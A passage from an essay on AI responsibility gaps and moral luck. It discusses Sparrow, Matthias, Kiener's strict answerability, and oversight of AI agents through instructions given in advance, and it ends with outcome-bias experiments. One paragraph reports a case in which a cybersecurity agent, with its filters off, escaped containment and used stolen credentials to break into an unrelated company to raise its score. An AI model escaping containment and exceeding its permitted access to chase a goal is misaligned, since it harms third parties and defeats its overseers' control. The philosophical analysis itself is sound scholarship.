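Sparrow defends the first premise by appealing to respect. He thinks that if nobody has to take responsibility for killing enemy soldiers, the side that kills them is treating them like vermin. He also thinks the soldiers' grieving relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave a death for which nobody is responsible. But he objects to weapons that typically cause such deaths, and he thinks this is part of what is wrong with landmines.

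The control principle appears in the third premise. Sparrow says that blaming the officer means sometimes holding her "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control". In *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, Danaher (2017) calls this passage the classic statement of the argument. As with Matthias's first step, much depends on whether the officer needed control over the particular bombing or only over the decision to risk it.

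The second premise rests on the different idea that nobody else can be responsible for what an agent does in pursuit of its own ends. This idea would excuse programmers even for harms they had foreseen, so it has little to do with luck. It is also hard to apply to actual machines. Sparrow expects even very advanced machines to fall into a grey area, where they are too independent for other people to be responsible for what they do but not independent enough to be responsible themselves. It is not clear why this should excuse anyone, since an owner who leaves the gate open is still to blame when their dog bites someone, even though the dog chooses whom to bite and is not responsible for biting.

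### What is missing when nobody is to blame

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that people who write about "the" responsibility gap are often discussing different problems. They distinguish four gaps. Their term for blameworthiness is "culpability".

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who is to blame for a wrong | A car with an automated driving system crashes in a way that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
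| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to one another | A doctor cannot tell a patient why she reached a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | A government relies on a private company's system that outsiders cannot easily examine |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Engineers consider only the technical benefits of a system |

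Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with gaps in culpability. Of the four kinds of gap, this is the only one that luck in results could plausibly create, because the others can exist before anything has gone wrong. When Alder and Birch skipped a test to save a week, both firms would have had a gap in active responsibility even if no patient had ever died.

A gap in culpability can also arise without a machine that learns. Large organisations have long had what philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that each has a reasonable excuse. An automated car may involve a driver, a manufacturer, several software companies, the other drivers whose data the system learns from, and at least one regulator. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the gap associated with AI reduces to this older problem and to questions about whether groups can be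 responsible.

A gap in culpability can mean either that nobody is blameworthy or that somebody is blameworthy, but not for this particular harm. Zimmerman distinguishes how much a person is to blame from what the person is to blame for, which helps to separate these two cases.

Suppose that people are blameworthy for taking unjustified risks. In the careless version, Alder and Birch took the same unjustified risk, so they are equally blameworthy whether or not anyone dies. A regulator who looks only at deaths will miss half of this blame. Still, there may be no one to blame for the death itself. Zimmerman would say that Alder is to blame for it. Andrew Khoury holds that results affect neither how much people are to blame nor what they are to blame for, a view that Rolffs (2023), in *Resultant moral luck and the scope of moral responsibility*, describes as more resolute. If Khoury is right,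 the patient's family can blame Alder for skipping the test but not for the death, although Alder deserves just as much blame as it would on Zimmerman's view.

In the careful version, neither firm took an unjustified risk. Nobody did anything wrong, so nobody is blameworthy for anything the firms did. This gap remains whatever one thinks about luck in results. Luck explains why this patient died and others did not, but it doesn't explain why nobody is to blame. The case is like the loss of the Mars vehicle, except that the loss is much worse and falls on one family. Someone may still have to answer for the death, as Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility*.

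### Demirtas: not new, inevitable and unproblematic

Huzeyfe Demirtas accepts that responsibility gaps exist but doesn't think they are a reason to avoid AI. In his dissertation, *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI* (Demirtas, 2023), he argues that praise and blame depend only on factors internal to a person, not on results.

Demirtas first argues that the gap is not new. Arrows have always been able to hit bystanders, and cars can fail despite every precaution. A learning system is unpredictable by design, whereas a car is unpredictable only when something breaks, but he does not see why this should affect the user's responsibility. He thinks AI is at most harder to predict, which is a difference of degree. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, similarly trace the debate back to older disputes about the significance of resentment and other reactions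 to wrongdoing. Demirtas's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI raises an entirely new moral problem. It is less effective against Matthias's fear that such cases will multiply, because a large enough difference of degree would justify that fear.

Demirtas also argues that the gap is inevitable, by asking which results could affect blame:

- It cannot be all of them. If someone flips a light switch that, unknown to him, starts a torture machine in the next room, he is not to blame for the torture.
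- It might be only the results that the person expected or should have expected. But people can reasonably expect things that never happen, so on this view it is the expectation that matters and not the actual result.
- It might be only results that were both to be expected and actual. Demirtas thinks there is nothing to support this except an insistence that actual results matter.

The third point is too quick, because two conditions can both be necessary although neither is sufficient. A lucky guess is not knowledge even if it is true, but truth is still necessary for knowledge, since a well-supported belief is not knowledge if it is false. Similarly, perhaps Alder is to blame for the death in the careless version because it should have foreseen such a death and because the death occurred. The failure of foresight connects the death to Alder, and if nobody had died, there would be no death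 to blame Alder for. This defends the claim that results affect what people are to blame for, but it gives no reason to think that the death makes Alder more blameworthy.

Demirtas's definition also makes gaps very easy to find. For him, there is a gap whenever an AI system causes something bad that does not affect anyone's responsibility, and he thinks results never affect anyone's responsibility. So on his view there is a gap even if a soldier sends out a drone while foreseeing that it will wrongly kill a civilian. Most people would not call this a gap, because the soldier is fully blameworthy.

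His case that gaps are unproblematic is the strongest part of the argument. In his main example, a soldier deploys a drone that mistakes a civilian for a threat and kills him. If she took every reasonable precaution, the death is a terrible accident like many others. If she knowingly omitted an inspection, she became blameworthy when she launched the drone, and would be equally so if the civilian had survived. The army can therefore punish her without settling whether she is to blame for the death. She may also owe something to the family, since people can have such duties without being at fault, as when a farmer must pay for damage an animal has done.

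This answers Sparrow if he requires only that someone be open to punishment when carelessness leads a weapon to kill civilians. But the soldier can be punished only if others know she skipped the inspection. Demirtas admits that if nobody had died, others might have no firm reason to think her blameworthy. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can routinely excuse themselves will take less care. On Demirtas's view, the soldier has no excuse, but unless someone checks the inspection records, she can expect to get away with skipping inspections most of the time.

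### Choosing to switch a system on

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, argues that people retain more control over AI than Matthias and Sparrow supposed. He describes a factory that builds cars automatically after a person presses a start button. One day a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car without it instead of stopping. Calderonio denies that the robots decided to do this, because they could not refuse to start and adapted only to achieve a purpose a human had given them. For the same reason, he thinks Sparrow's comparison with parents fails for people who use AI. Children eventually act without their parents, but an AI system always needs someone to activate it.

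The officer in Sparrow's example could have chosen not to launch the autonomous weapon, and she could foresee that it might make errors. Calderonio concludes that she can be to blame for what the weapon did.

He is right that the officer controlled something important. But the man who flips Demirtas's light switch has complete control over flipping it and is still not to blame for the torture. If the officer differs from him, it is because she could foresee the danger, and knowing that the weapon "might make errors" is very weak foresight. Every developer, including Alder in the careful version, knows that much about every system. If that were enough for blame, it would be blameworthy to switch on a medical system that saves a thousand lives and causes one death. A better test is whether the danger she could foresee was large and avoidable enough to make launching the weapon unreasonable.

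Calderonio does not claim to have closed the gap completely. He says that putting full responsibility on the person who pressed the button "may be too much" when the robots' behaviour was unforeseeable. Focusing on activation also raises a practical difficulty. The hospital switches on the scheduling agent, but it may know less about the risk than Alder, which knows which tests it ran.

### Choosing the odds

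In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, communication researcher Martin Hilbert (2026) points out that people give every machine-learning system an objective before it learns anything. They then choose its training data, where to deploy it, what to ask it and how to monitor it. He thinks courts should work out which of these choices made a harm foreseeable and divide liability accordingly.

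Hilbert compares an AI system to a die. The manufacturer of a die that always lands on the same number has chosen that result, while the manufacturer of a fair die chooses only the odds. If rolling the same number five times in a row would cause damage, the manufacturer cannot know who will roll such a streak, but it can work out how likely one is and change the design or warn buyers. Hilbert describes a large language model as a die with astronomically many sides. Its developer does not choose the words a particular user reads, but does choose the process that makes some words more likely than others. Because the outputs are random, the developer is therefore culpable for its choice of distribution rather than for the single output, and the degree of culpability depends on what it knew or should have known about rare, harmful outputs.

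Hilbert puts the chance of the damaging streak at 0.01%. That is roughly right for one given number:

(1/6)⁵ = 1/7,776 ≈ 0.013%.

But in his example a streak of any number causes the damage, so the chance is six times as high, or about 0.08%. The slip does not affect his argument, and it also illustrates it. A manufacturer that printed 0.01% on the box would have understated the danger by a factor of nearly eight, which would be a fault in its process even if no buyer ever rolled the same number five times in a row.

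In one of Hilbert's real cases, testers turned off the safety filters on an AI agent to measure its raw ability in cybersecurity. The agent escaped its containment and used stolen credentials to break into an unrelated company, taking about 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days to get a higher score. People chose the objective, turned off the filters and relied on the containment, but the case at first looks like a textbook responsibility gap because no one chose that company as a target. Hilbert thinks people's responsibility is deeper when a system does something unexpected in pursuit of a goal they gave it. It would be safer to say that this depends on how good their reasons were for trusting the containment.

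Hilbert shows that there are always human choices to examine, but not that someone always chose badly. Matthias discusses a program that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its programmer has set it to report cancer when in doubt, because a missed cancer is more dangerous than a false alarm. In Hilbert's terms, the programmer has chosen a distribution of errors. Matthias thinks it is the best one available, and that the programmer is not to blame for a patient's false alarm if everyone knew the program's limits. That seems correct by Hilbert's own standard of what a developer should have known. Hilbert's argument therefore closes the responsibility gap only when the odds were unreasonable and someone should have realised it.

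### Luck among millions of uses

An outcome that is mostly luck for one user can be almost certain for a large group. Suppose that people use a system 10 million times a year, and that each use has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing serious harm. The expected number of harms is

10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100.

If the failures are independent of one another, the standard deviation, or the typical chance variation in the total, is about √100 = 10. A less careful developer with twice the failure rate should expect about 200 harms, with a standard deviation of about 14. A regulator who drew a line at 150 would misjudge either developer in fewer than one year in 5,000. At this scale, results are a very good guide to process. With only 10,000 uses a year, results would be a poor guide, because the more careful developer would have a 90% chance of a year without harm and the less careful one would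 have an 82% chance.

Hilbert cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million weekly users and 20 billion messages, this comes to 630,000 people and 2 million messages every week. The figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, and some people in any population this large will be in crisis. But OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying that such cases are unforeseeable. It cannot know which users will be in crisis next week, but it can be sure that there will be hundreds of thousands of them. If each user independently had a 0.07% chance of showing these signs, the weekly total would typically vary by only about 800. OpenAI therefore has to plan for how ChatGPT responds to such people.

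A low rate does not make a harm negligible. Hilbert counts 256 aircraft hijackings in the United States since 1961, about one in every two million departures. Few people think this is too rare to justify airport security. He reports that hijackings fell from dozens a year to almost none after mandatory screening began in 1973.

Even when the number of harms is large, there can still be a responsibility gap for particular victims. If carelessness doubles the number of harms from 100 to 200, then about 100 of the victims would have been harmed anyway, and there may be no way to tell which. The developer is clearly to blame for raising the risk and, on Zimmerman's view, for about 100 of the harms. But for any one victim, there is only an even chance that carelessness was the cause. Compensation schemes deal with a similar problem. Hilbert notes that claims for radiation exposure succeed once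 it is as likely as not that the exposure caused the illness.

The calculation also assumed that failures are independent, which is often false for AI systems because every copy may share the same flaw. If failures come in batches of 100, each from a single hidden flaw, luck again matters a great deal, even over 10 million uses. The more careful developer still expects 100 harms a year, but from an average of one batch, and the standard deviation rises from 10 to 100. That developer has a 37% chance of a year without harm, and a developer with twice the rate has a 14% chance.

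A catastrophe is the extreme case. Suppose one developer runs a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe each year and another runs a 2% risk. If a regulator initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be either one, a year without a catastrophe should raise the probability that it is the safer one from 50% to 50.3%. After 20 such years the probability would be only 55%, and it would take about 290 to reach 95%. Even a catastrophe in the first year would leave a one in three chance that this was the safer developer. Anyone who wants to know which developer is taking the greater risk has to examine their processes.

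Minor failures can help because there are more of them. By the made-up odds given earlier, Alder's agent drops an urgent appointment at one hospital in 500, and one such lapse in 100 ends in a death. If Alder supplied 5,000 hospitals, it should expect

5,000 × 1/500 = 10

dropped appointments but only 0.1 deaths. The flaw would very probably show itself before it killed anyone, provided that hospital staff reported the dropped appointments.

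### Whether blame worked before AI

Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, thinks philosophers should worry less about responsibility gaps, partly because people may not report errors if they expect to be blamed for them. Gogoshin assumes that such gaps arise where AI is in use, but denies that they are unique to AI or result from AI itself. Gogoshin also denies that they threaten what is valuable about responsibility, which is mainly that it encourages people to behave well and repair the harm they do. Blame often serves these purposes badly, because it can make people less willing to reform and teach them to avoid censure instead of harm. In practice, blame also often depends more on results than on control. If so, Matthias was trying to protect a system that never worked the way he described.

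Gogoshin takes two examples of an alternative from the philosopher Bruce Waller. In Toyota's early years, managers fired workers for mistakes, so workers hid them, and cars left the assembly line with multiple defects. Toyota later began treating reports of problems as valuable contributions and looking for causes in the whole system, and it earned a reputation for quality. According to Waller, errors in air traffic control also fell dramatically after a similar change. Gogoshin proposes that an AI system should be deployed only if the people with a legitimate stake in it first endorse its deployment, knowing how often and how badly it is likely to fail.

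Two success stories are limited evidence, since other things may have changed at the same time. Both come from organisations whose leaders wanted to find the errors, whereas an AI company may prefer that nobody outside finds its errors. Sparing a hospital clerk from blame for reporting a dropped appointment is also easier to justify than sparing an executive who hides the report. Gogoshin's proposal requires companies to be honest about their error rates, and it is hard to see why someone who lied about them should escape blame. The proposal also offers little help with failures that nobody can estimate in advance. Even if the practice of blame was already flawed, AI could make it worse.

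Matthias has shifted his emphasis from machine learning to companies like Google and Apple, and to rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". He says in The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023) that closing the gap means tackling them. The difficulty there is that people who may well be blameworthy never have to face the consequences, which can be explained without bad luck or an unpredictable machine.

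## Answering for harm without being at fault

Even when nobody is to blame for a death, somebody may owe the family an explanation or an apology. Several philosophers argue that a bad result changes what a person has to do afterwards but not how much blame the person deserves. If they are right, then in the careful version of the two-firms example, Alder owes something that Birch does not, and we can say so without giving up the control principle.

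These views start from an example in Williams's half of the 1976 exchange. A lorry driver runs over a child who darts into the road. The driver did nothing wrong. He was sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed, and unlike Nagel's driver, who had neglected his brakes, he had kept his lorry in good repair.

### What the lorry driver feels

Williams thought the driver would feel agent-regret. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, explains the term by comparing it with ordinary regret and remorse. Someone who hears about the accident on the news may feel ordinary regret, which is the wish that it had not happened. People can also regret things that nobody did, such as a hot summer. Someone who feels remorse believes he has done wrong and accepts a duty to apologise and make amends. Agent-regret is like remorse because only the person who caused the harm can feel it and it makes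 him want to put things right, but he can feel it without believing that he was at fault.

The driver's feeling differs from a bystander's regret in more than strength. It also goes beyond wishing that someone else had been at the wheel, since Sussman points out that the driver's friends and family can wish that too. But they cannot make amends for having killed the child. Williams also thought that the driver has to make these amends himself, and that a payment from a common insurance fund could not replace them.

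### Whether the feeling is fitting or only understandable

The driver's friends will rightly tell him that it was not his fault, but they would think less of him if he had told himself so straight away and felt no need to speak to the parents. Williams concluded that agent-regret is not a mistake, and that only "an insane concept of rationality" would rule it out.

Sussman thinks this is too quick, because a decent person might well have the feeling even if it were irrational. People are biased in their own favour, so a driver who has just killed a child should not trust his own judgment that he was careful. Withholding an apology he owed would also be much worse than offering one that nobody needed. The parents will probably blame him at first, and it would be cruel to argue with them then. These explanations fit the fact that people do not expect agent-regret to last. Williams himself thought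 the driver should work through it over time.

Sussman thinks the driver would still have something to make up for even once everyone knew he was faultless. As the lorry bore down on the child, another motorist could have been entitled to ram it to save her, although its driver was innocent. Luck had briefly made the driver and the child's family enemies. People have no special ritual for ending such a conflict, so they use an apology instead. By apologising, the driver acknowledges that the parents were entitled to treat him as an enemy and may still want nothing to do with him.

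This account gives the driver something other than fault to apologise for, but it depends on the disputed claim that people may use force against an innocent threat. It also fits a lorry better than a scheduling agent, because Alder's agent failed to help a patient who was already ill, which is hard to call an attack.

Agent-regret can also be harmful. *Treating the innocent victims of trolleys and war* describes moral injury in soldiers as its "pathological cousin". Moral injury involves lasting guilt, shame and feelings of worthlessness, often over acts that were justified or blameless. It affects 12% to 18% of returning US troops. If it is good for the driver to feel agent-regret, it is also good for his friends to try to talk him out of it. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* argues that people need better ways to respond, without blame, to those who harm someone by accident, and suggests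 tort law and restorative justice as sources of ideas.

The driver's obligations are separate from his feelings. He could have a duty to meet the parents even if agent-regret were irrational, and an engineer could feel terrible about a patient she owes nothing.

### Taking responsibility at the edge of one's agency

David Enoch and Marmor argued that results do not affect blame, but Enoch has also written about what people should do after harm they are not to blame for. In a 2012 essay he used the term "penumbral agency", after the half-shaded edge of a shadow, for things that are neither clearly a person's own doing nor clearly outside it. According to Kiener, Enoch thinks the lorry driver is not responsible for the death immediately after the accident, but can make himself responsible by declaring that he is, and ought to do so. Enoch's other cases include parents whose child has done wrong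 and citizens whose country has committed crimes.

Enoch separates taking responsibility from self-reproach. Sussman objects that this misdescribes the driver's experience, since real drivers reproach themselves. The separation is still useful as an account of what people owe, because it lets Enoch hold that Alder must do more than Birch after a death even though the two firms are equally to blame.

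The main objection is that nobody can create responsibility just by announcing it. If a stranger told the parents that she was taking responsibility for the accident, they would be baffled. Something about the driver's connection to the death must already give him a reason to step forward.

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, calls this connection moral entanglement and says it arises when it is unclear where one's own agency ends and another's begins. For example, a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. Parents who only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, would overlook part of what being a parent involves. They ought to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up, although they did not pour the gravy.

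Goetze thinks the designers of autonomous systems are in a similar position. They choose the training data, write the reward function (the formula that scores a system's behaviour during training) and decide when training is complete. The system's behaviour therefore reflects their intentions, even if none of them intended a particular act. Suppose an autonomous weapon wrongly kills a child. Its designers may not be to blame, but Goetze thinks they should apologise, explain what happened, offer compensation if they can and change the system. Perhaps they should also give up their military contracts. Designers can also take some of the credit when a system does good, much as parents take pride in a child who behaves well.

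Goetze says that entanglement creates an obligation when the connection is central to a person's identity, and only a weaker reason when it is not. This is hard to accept, because an engineer who sees her work as just a job would then owe victims less than a colleague who takes pride in it. It seems more plausible that what they owe depends on the work they agreed to do.

### Strict answerability

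Kiener's account does depend on people's roles. He begins with what he calls the Lorry Driver Paradox, which Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, describes in roughly this way:

1. The driver is not morally responsible for the child's death.
2. He ought to apologise to the family and explain himself.
3. People owe apologies and explanations only for things they are responsible for.

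Each claim is plausible, but they cannot all be true. Kiener's solution is that the driver is not blameworthy for the death but is answerable for it, and that answerability is enough for him to owe an explanation. His account of how this comes about has four steps:

1. A role or activity brings a duty to guard against a certain type of harm. Drivers must guard against hitting people, and developers of medical AI must guard against misdiagnosis.
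2. Anyone who has such a duty has a chance to act on it in advance by taking precautions.
3. If that person then causes harm of this type, or contributes to it, the person is answerable for it. This is so even if the precautions were perfect and the accident was unforeseeable.
4. The people harmed may demand an answer, and the answerable person must give one.

Someone answerable for harm can offer a justification or an excuse, deny having caused the harm, or say that guarding against it was somebody else's job. Sometimes they can only acknowledge what happened or apologise. The lorry driver can simply say that he did his best and that what happened was beyond his control. Evidence of care can clear an answerable person of blame, but it makes no difference under strict liability in law.

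The duty in the first step limits the account. If someone opens a door and breaks a vase that happened to be behind it, Kiener thinks no explanation or apology is due, because people have no general duty to guard against breaking vases. Most people would probably say sorry anyway. Either they are being more polite than they have to be, or causing harm matters even without a duty.

For the third step, Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner's view that reasons do not disappear when someone fails to act on them. A parent who has a reason to take the children to the beach today, but cannot, should take them tomorrow or make it up to them in some other way. Likewise, Kiener thinks, the driver's duty to protect people still gives him reasons to act after the child has died, and the next best thing he can do is answer to the parents. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing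 to do with him, he would disrespect them and add a further harm. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, not as a proof.

The beach comparison is imperfect because the parent did not do what the reason called for, while the driver did everything anyone could ask of him. Kiener replies that the driver still fell short in one sense, since his precautions were meant to prevent such a death and did not. A critic can accept that and still ask why an unlucky failure should leave the driver owing anything.

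### Shoemaker's objection

The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the lorry driver is answerable. He thinks people are answerable only for things that reflect their judgement. One sign that a harm reflects someone's judgement is that it makes sense for him to review how he made his decisions and change something to prevent a repetition. The careful driver has nothing to change. Shoemaker adds that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they were doing. The driver had none, because he could not have known that a child was about to run out.

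Kiener agrees that answerability requires an opportunity to respond to the reasons against a harm, but he thinks this opportunity can come earlier. As Baum and colleagues explain his reply, taking a precaution is one way of responding to those reasons. The driver could not respond to this particular child, but he could respond to the danger of hitting children by maintaining his brakes and watching the road, so he had the required opportunity.

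This shows that the driver can answer for his precautions. Shoemaker could accept that and still deny that the driver is answerable for the death. But then every careful driver who used the road that day would be as answerable as he is, and it would be hard to explain why the parents may demand an explanation from him in particular. Kiener's view easily explains why they may. Shoemaker might say that the driver should talk to the parents out of kindness, or because he knows what happened. But a passer-by who saw everything would know that too, and would not owe them an apology.

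On Kiener's view, then, luck in results helps determine who is answerable. This is not moral luck in the stricter sense, which concerns only praise and blame, but luck can affect blame indirectly. Suppose the directors of both firms are equally callous. The patient's family asks Alder's director for an explanation, and she refuses to see them. She is now to blame for the refusal, while nobody has asked Birch's director for anything. This is circumstantial luck, and anyone who denies that it affects blame would have to say that the two directors are equally blameworthy.

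### An abundance of answerable people

Matthias and Sparrow looked for someone who controlled what an autonomous system did and found nobody. Kiener instead identifies many people who contributed to the harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that type. After a self-driving car crash, they could include software engineers, testers, interface designers, compliance officers, executives and the car's user.

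In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designed a car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash. He agrees with Zimmerman that each person's responsibility does not shrink when more people share it. Nobody is only partly answerable, though someone who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer.

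In another example, a glitch in Dan's settings makes the car speed up, but if it had not, a malfunction in Carol's backup system would have. Kiener concludes that only Dan has to answer to the victims, because Carol's system did not cause anything. Carol escapes only because Dan's glitch came first. Investigators who questioned only the people answerable in Kiener's sense would miss the dangerous fault in Carol's system, which other cars could share. Routine checks are therefore still needed to find faults that have not yet hurt anyone, even if victims can demand answers.

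Matthias and Sparrow mainly found that there was nobody to blame, and having many answerable people does not change that. Kiener replies that there is a gap only if something is both missing and needed. For example, we don't call it a responsibility gap that nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets. He challenges his opponents to explain why people would still need blame if everyone answerable gave a proper answer.

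### Oversight by instructions given in advance

Baum and colleagues, who include Kiener, applied strict answerability to AI agents in 2026. In their main example, the head of a research group has an agent that sorts her messages, drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests. It deals with dozens of items an hour, so she writes instructions in advance instead of approving each one. The instructions set out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, what it should weigh and when it must ask her. Afterwards she reads its records and revises the instructions.

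Suppose the agent declines so many meetings that a student is cut off from supervision, although no single refusal looks alarming. The head of the group did not foresee or control these refusals. Baum and colleagues think we should judge her by whether her instructions protected what someone in her position has to protect, and whether she checked the records often enough for the risks involved. If both are true, she owes the student an answer but is not to blame. If her instructions or checks were careless, she may be to blame. If the instructions were good but the agent was not built to follow them reliably, its provider has to answer. The student is entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent declined a particular meeting.

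Such instructions redistribute moral luck but do not remove it, as with the hospitals' rules for unreadable dates. Baum and colleagues consider the objection that this turns bad luck into fault, because after any harm someone can say that the instructions should have covered it. They reply that the head of the group is answerable whether or not she was lucky in the cases she faced, and that she can be excused for omissions she could not reasonably have noticed. They concede that luck affects whether her answer is a justification, an excuse or an admission that exposes her to blame.

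That concession could mean that luck determines whose fault comes to light, or that luck determines who is judged to be at fault. Suppose two group heads write the same careless instructions, and only one has a student who badly needs help that month. Both are at fault, but only one has to explain herself. This is compatible with the control principle. It would be worse if a university judged careful instructions inadequate merely because a student came to harm. To avoid this, it would have to judge the instructions by what their author could have known when she wrote them, which dated records would help establish.

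Baum and colleagues also accept a demanding consequence of their view, which is that people should postpone high-risk uses if developers cannot yet build agents that reliably follow such instructions and keep readable records.

### What victims get from an answer

Answerability would give the relatives of people killed in war the explanation Sparrow thought they were owed. Kiener thinks the child's parents are entitled to hear from the driver even if they already know every fact about the accident.

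According to Goetze, blame is also a way to get emotional release and retribution, to tell wrongdoers that they behaved badly, and to push them to do better. In the careful version of the two-firms example, nobody did wrong, so none of this could properly apply to anyone. The family may want someone to suffer, but nobody deserves to. In the careless version, Alder would have to reveal the skipped test to answer honestly, and Kiener accepts that blame may be warranted once an inquiry finds fault. So in principle, putting answerability first does not deprive the family of anything they are owed.

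Alder may not answer honestly. A manager who skipped a test to save a week has an incentive to say that the firm did what any competent developer would do, and the family cannot see the test records. It would help if Alder had to prove that it took care, rather than the family having to prove that Alder was careless. Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, draws on criminal-law rules that reverse the burden of proof in this way.

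Even an honest explanation may not settle whether a patient received good care. Giubilini discusses doctors who rely on AI tools for diagnosis. If a tool misses a skin cancer, the doctor owes the patient an explanation, and she might say that the tool is more accurate than she is. Benjamin Lang, Sven Nyholm and Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby object that this answer assumes good care requires only using the more accurate tool. Perhaps the hospital should also have given the doctor more time with each patient. The patient needs a way to challenge the standard of care as well as to ask whether the doctor met it.

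An explanation also does not replace lost income. Baum and colleagues leave open who should pay compensation, but they think a claim is easier to pursue once it is clear who has to answer for the harm.

### Whether a firm can feel or express agent-regret

Agent-regret is a feeling, and it is doubtful that a company has feelings, though its employees do. Goetze thinks employees can be entangled with what their employer does even if they had no direct part in it, and the engineer who wrote Alder's date-reading code may feel much as the lorry driver does. But Williams thought amends had to be personal. Sussman compares the insurance fund to an official statement from a head of department, which could not satisfy a lecturer's need to apologise to a student he has insulted. A press release from Alder would also fail to make personal amends.

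How much a company's apology lacks depends on what the apology is for. If it is meant to show the family how the person who caused the death feels about it, a company cannot offer one. But a company can acknowledge that the family has a claim on it, explain what went wrong and fix the software. It can often do these things better than a single engineer, because it has the records and the money. Kiener describes answering as something one does, so a company might be answerable without feeling anything.

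But his examples of answerable parties are all individual people, and Baum and colleagues set aside cases in which an institution gives an agent its instructions. That leaves out most hospitals, as well as a difficulty specific to institutions. A driver who visits the parents has to face their anger, whereas a company can pay a spokesperson to do it. The family would get more from meeting the manager who approved the release, since she can tell them what she knew and why she went ahead.

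### Whether each party can pass the demand on

When the family asks what happened, Alder can point to the hospital, which wrote the agent's rules. The hospital can point to Alder, and both can point to whoever chose the date format years ago. On Kiener's view, none of this is an excuse, because what others did does not change what each party had a duty to do. If the family asks what the hospital did to catch dropped appointments, saying that Alder made the software does not answer the question.

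That is a good reply to anyone who pleads that many others were involved, but it does not make anybody answer. Kiener himself sees a dilemma here. Nobody has the means to hold every answerable person to account, and it would be arbitrary and unjust to single out a few. Suppose that 50 people helped to build and run a system that causes 100 serious harms a year despite proper care. If each of them owed an answer for each harm, they would owe

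50 × 100 = 5,000

answers a year, and most of these would soon be form letters.

Kiener's solution is for someone to step forward, as Enoch recommends. This person was already answerable, so she does not create responsibility out of nothing. By stepping forward, she gives others permission to question her, so singling her out is no longer unfair. This answers the main objection to Enoch's view, but it depends on the right person volunteering. A company that wanted to protect its executives could put forward a junior manager.

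Kiener also suggests that it may be right to begin with those who bear the most responsibility. He links this to how much each person contributed to the harm, which theories of causation disagree about. It would be easier to begin with whoever has the relevant records. Alder knows which tests it ran, and the hospital knows whether anyone phoned the patient. Baum and colleagues describe the order of questioning as a governance problem that is tractable because the responsible parties exist. But the family will be no better off until a rule requires a particular party to reply first and lets that party demand answers from the others.

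## Experiments on how people judge lucky and unlucky humans

Some arguments about moral luck, including Moore's argument from resentment and Domsky's objection to Wolf, start from a claim about what people think. Psychologists have tested such claims since the 1960s, mostly by giving people short stories that differ only in how they end. They call the resulting difference in judgments the outcome effect.

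The size of this effect depends on how many endings each person reads. In a between-subjects experiment, researchers randomly assign each participant to read one ending, so one group might read only about Alder and the other only about Birch. If the first group gives Alder more blame than the second gives Birch, the death probably influenced their judgments, but no participant has said that Alder is more to blame than Birch. In a within-subjects experiment, every participant reads both stories and judges both firms.

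The difference intuition is a comparison, so only a within-subjects experiment tests it directly. But outside the laboratory, people rarely compare two such cases. A newspaper reader reads about Alder and never about Birch, and a jury hears one case with one result. People could therefore reject moral luck when they think about it and still let luck influence most of their judgments. The within-subjects design also has a weakness, because participants who see two matching stories may guess what the researchers are looking for or repeat their first answer to seem consistent.

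### Good decisions that turn out badly

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions. In one story, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. If the figure of 70 applies to patients who survive the operation, the average age at death with surgery is

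0.92 × 70 + 0.08 × 55 = 68.8,

which is almost four years better than without it, even before counting the relief from pain. The students used a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). On average they gave the decision 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

Each student rated every story, with matching stories placed far apart. Among pairs that differed only in the result, students rated the successful decision higher in 44%, the unsuccessful one higher in 9%, and both equally in 46%. Many said they had remembered an earlier answer and repeated it, so the design probably hid part of the effect. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results ought to count. Seven said no but still gave successful decisions higher ratings. Four of the eight wrongly believed they had ignored the results.

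It can be reasonable to think worse of a decision because it turned out badly if the person who made it may have known something the judge does not. Baron and Hershey tried to rule this out by giving participants all the relevant information. They also used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there is nothing more to know. In one, a man could choose between $200 and an 80% chance of $300. When he gambled, 40 participants rated his decision an average of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30. When he took the $200, their average rating was 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. The result of one spin with known odds is not evidence of whether a bet was wise, so these participants made a mistake. But they were rating the quality of his thinking, not how much blame he deserved, and people may not make the same mistake in moral judgments.

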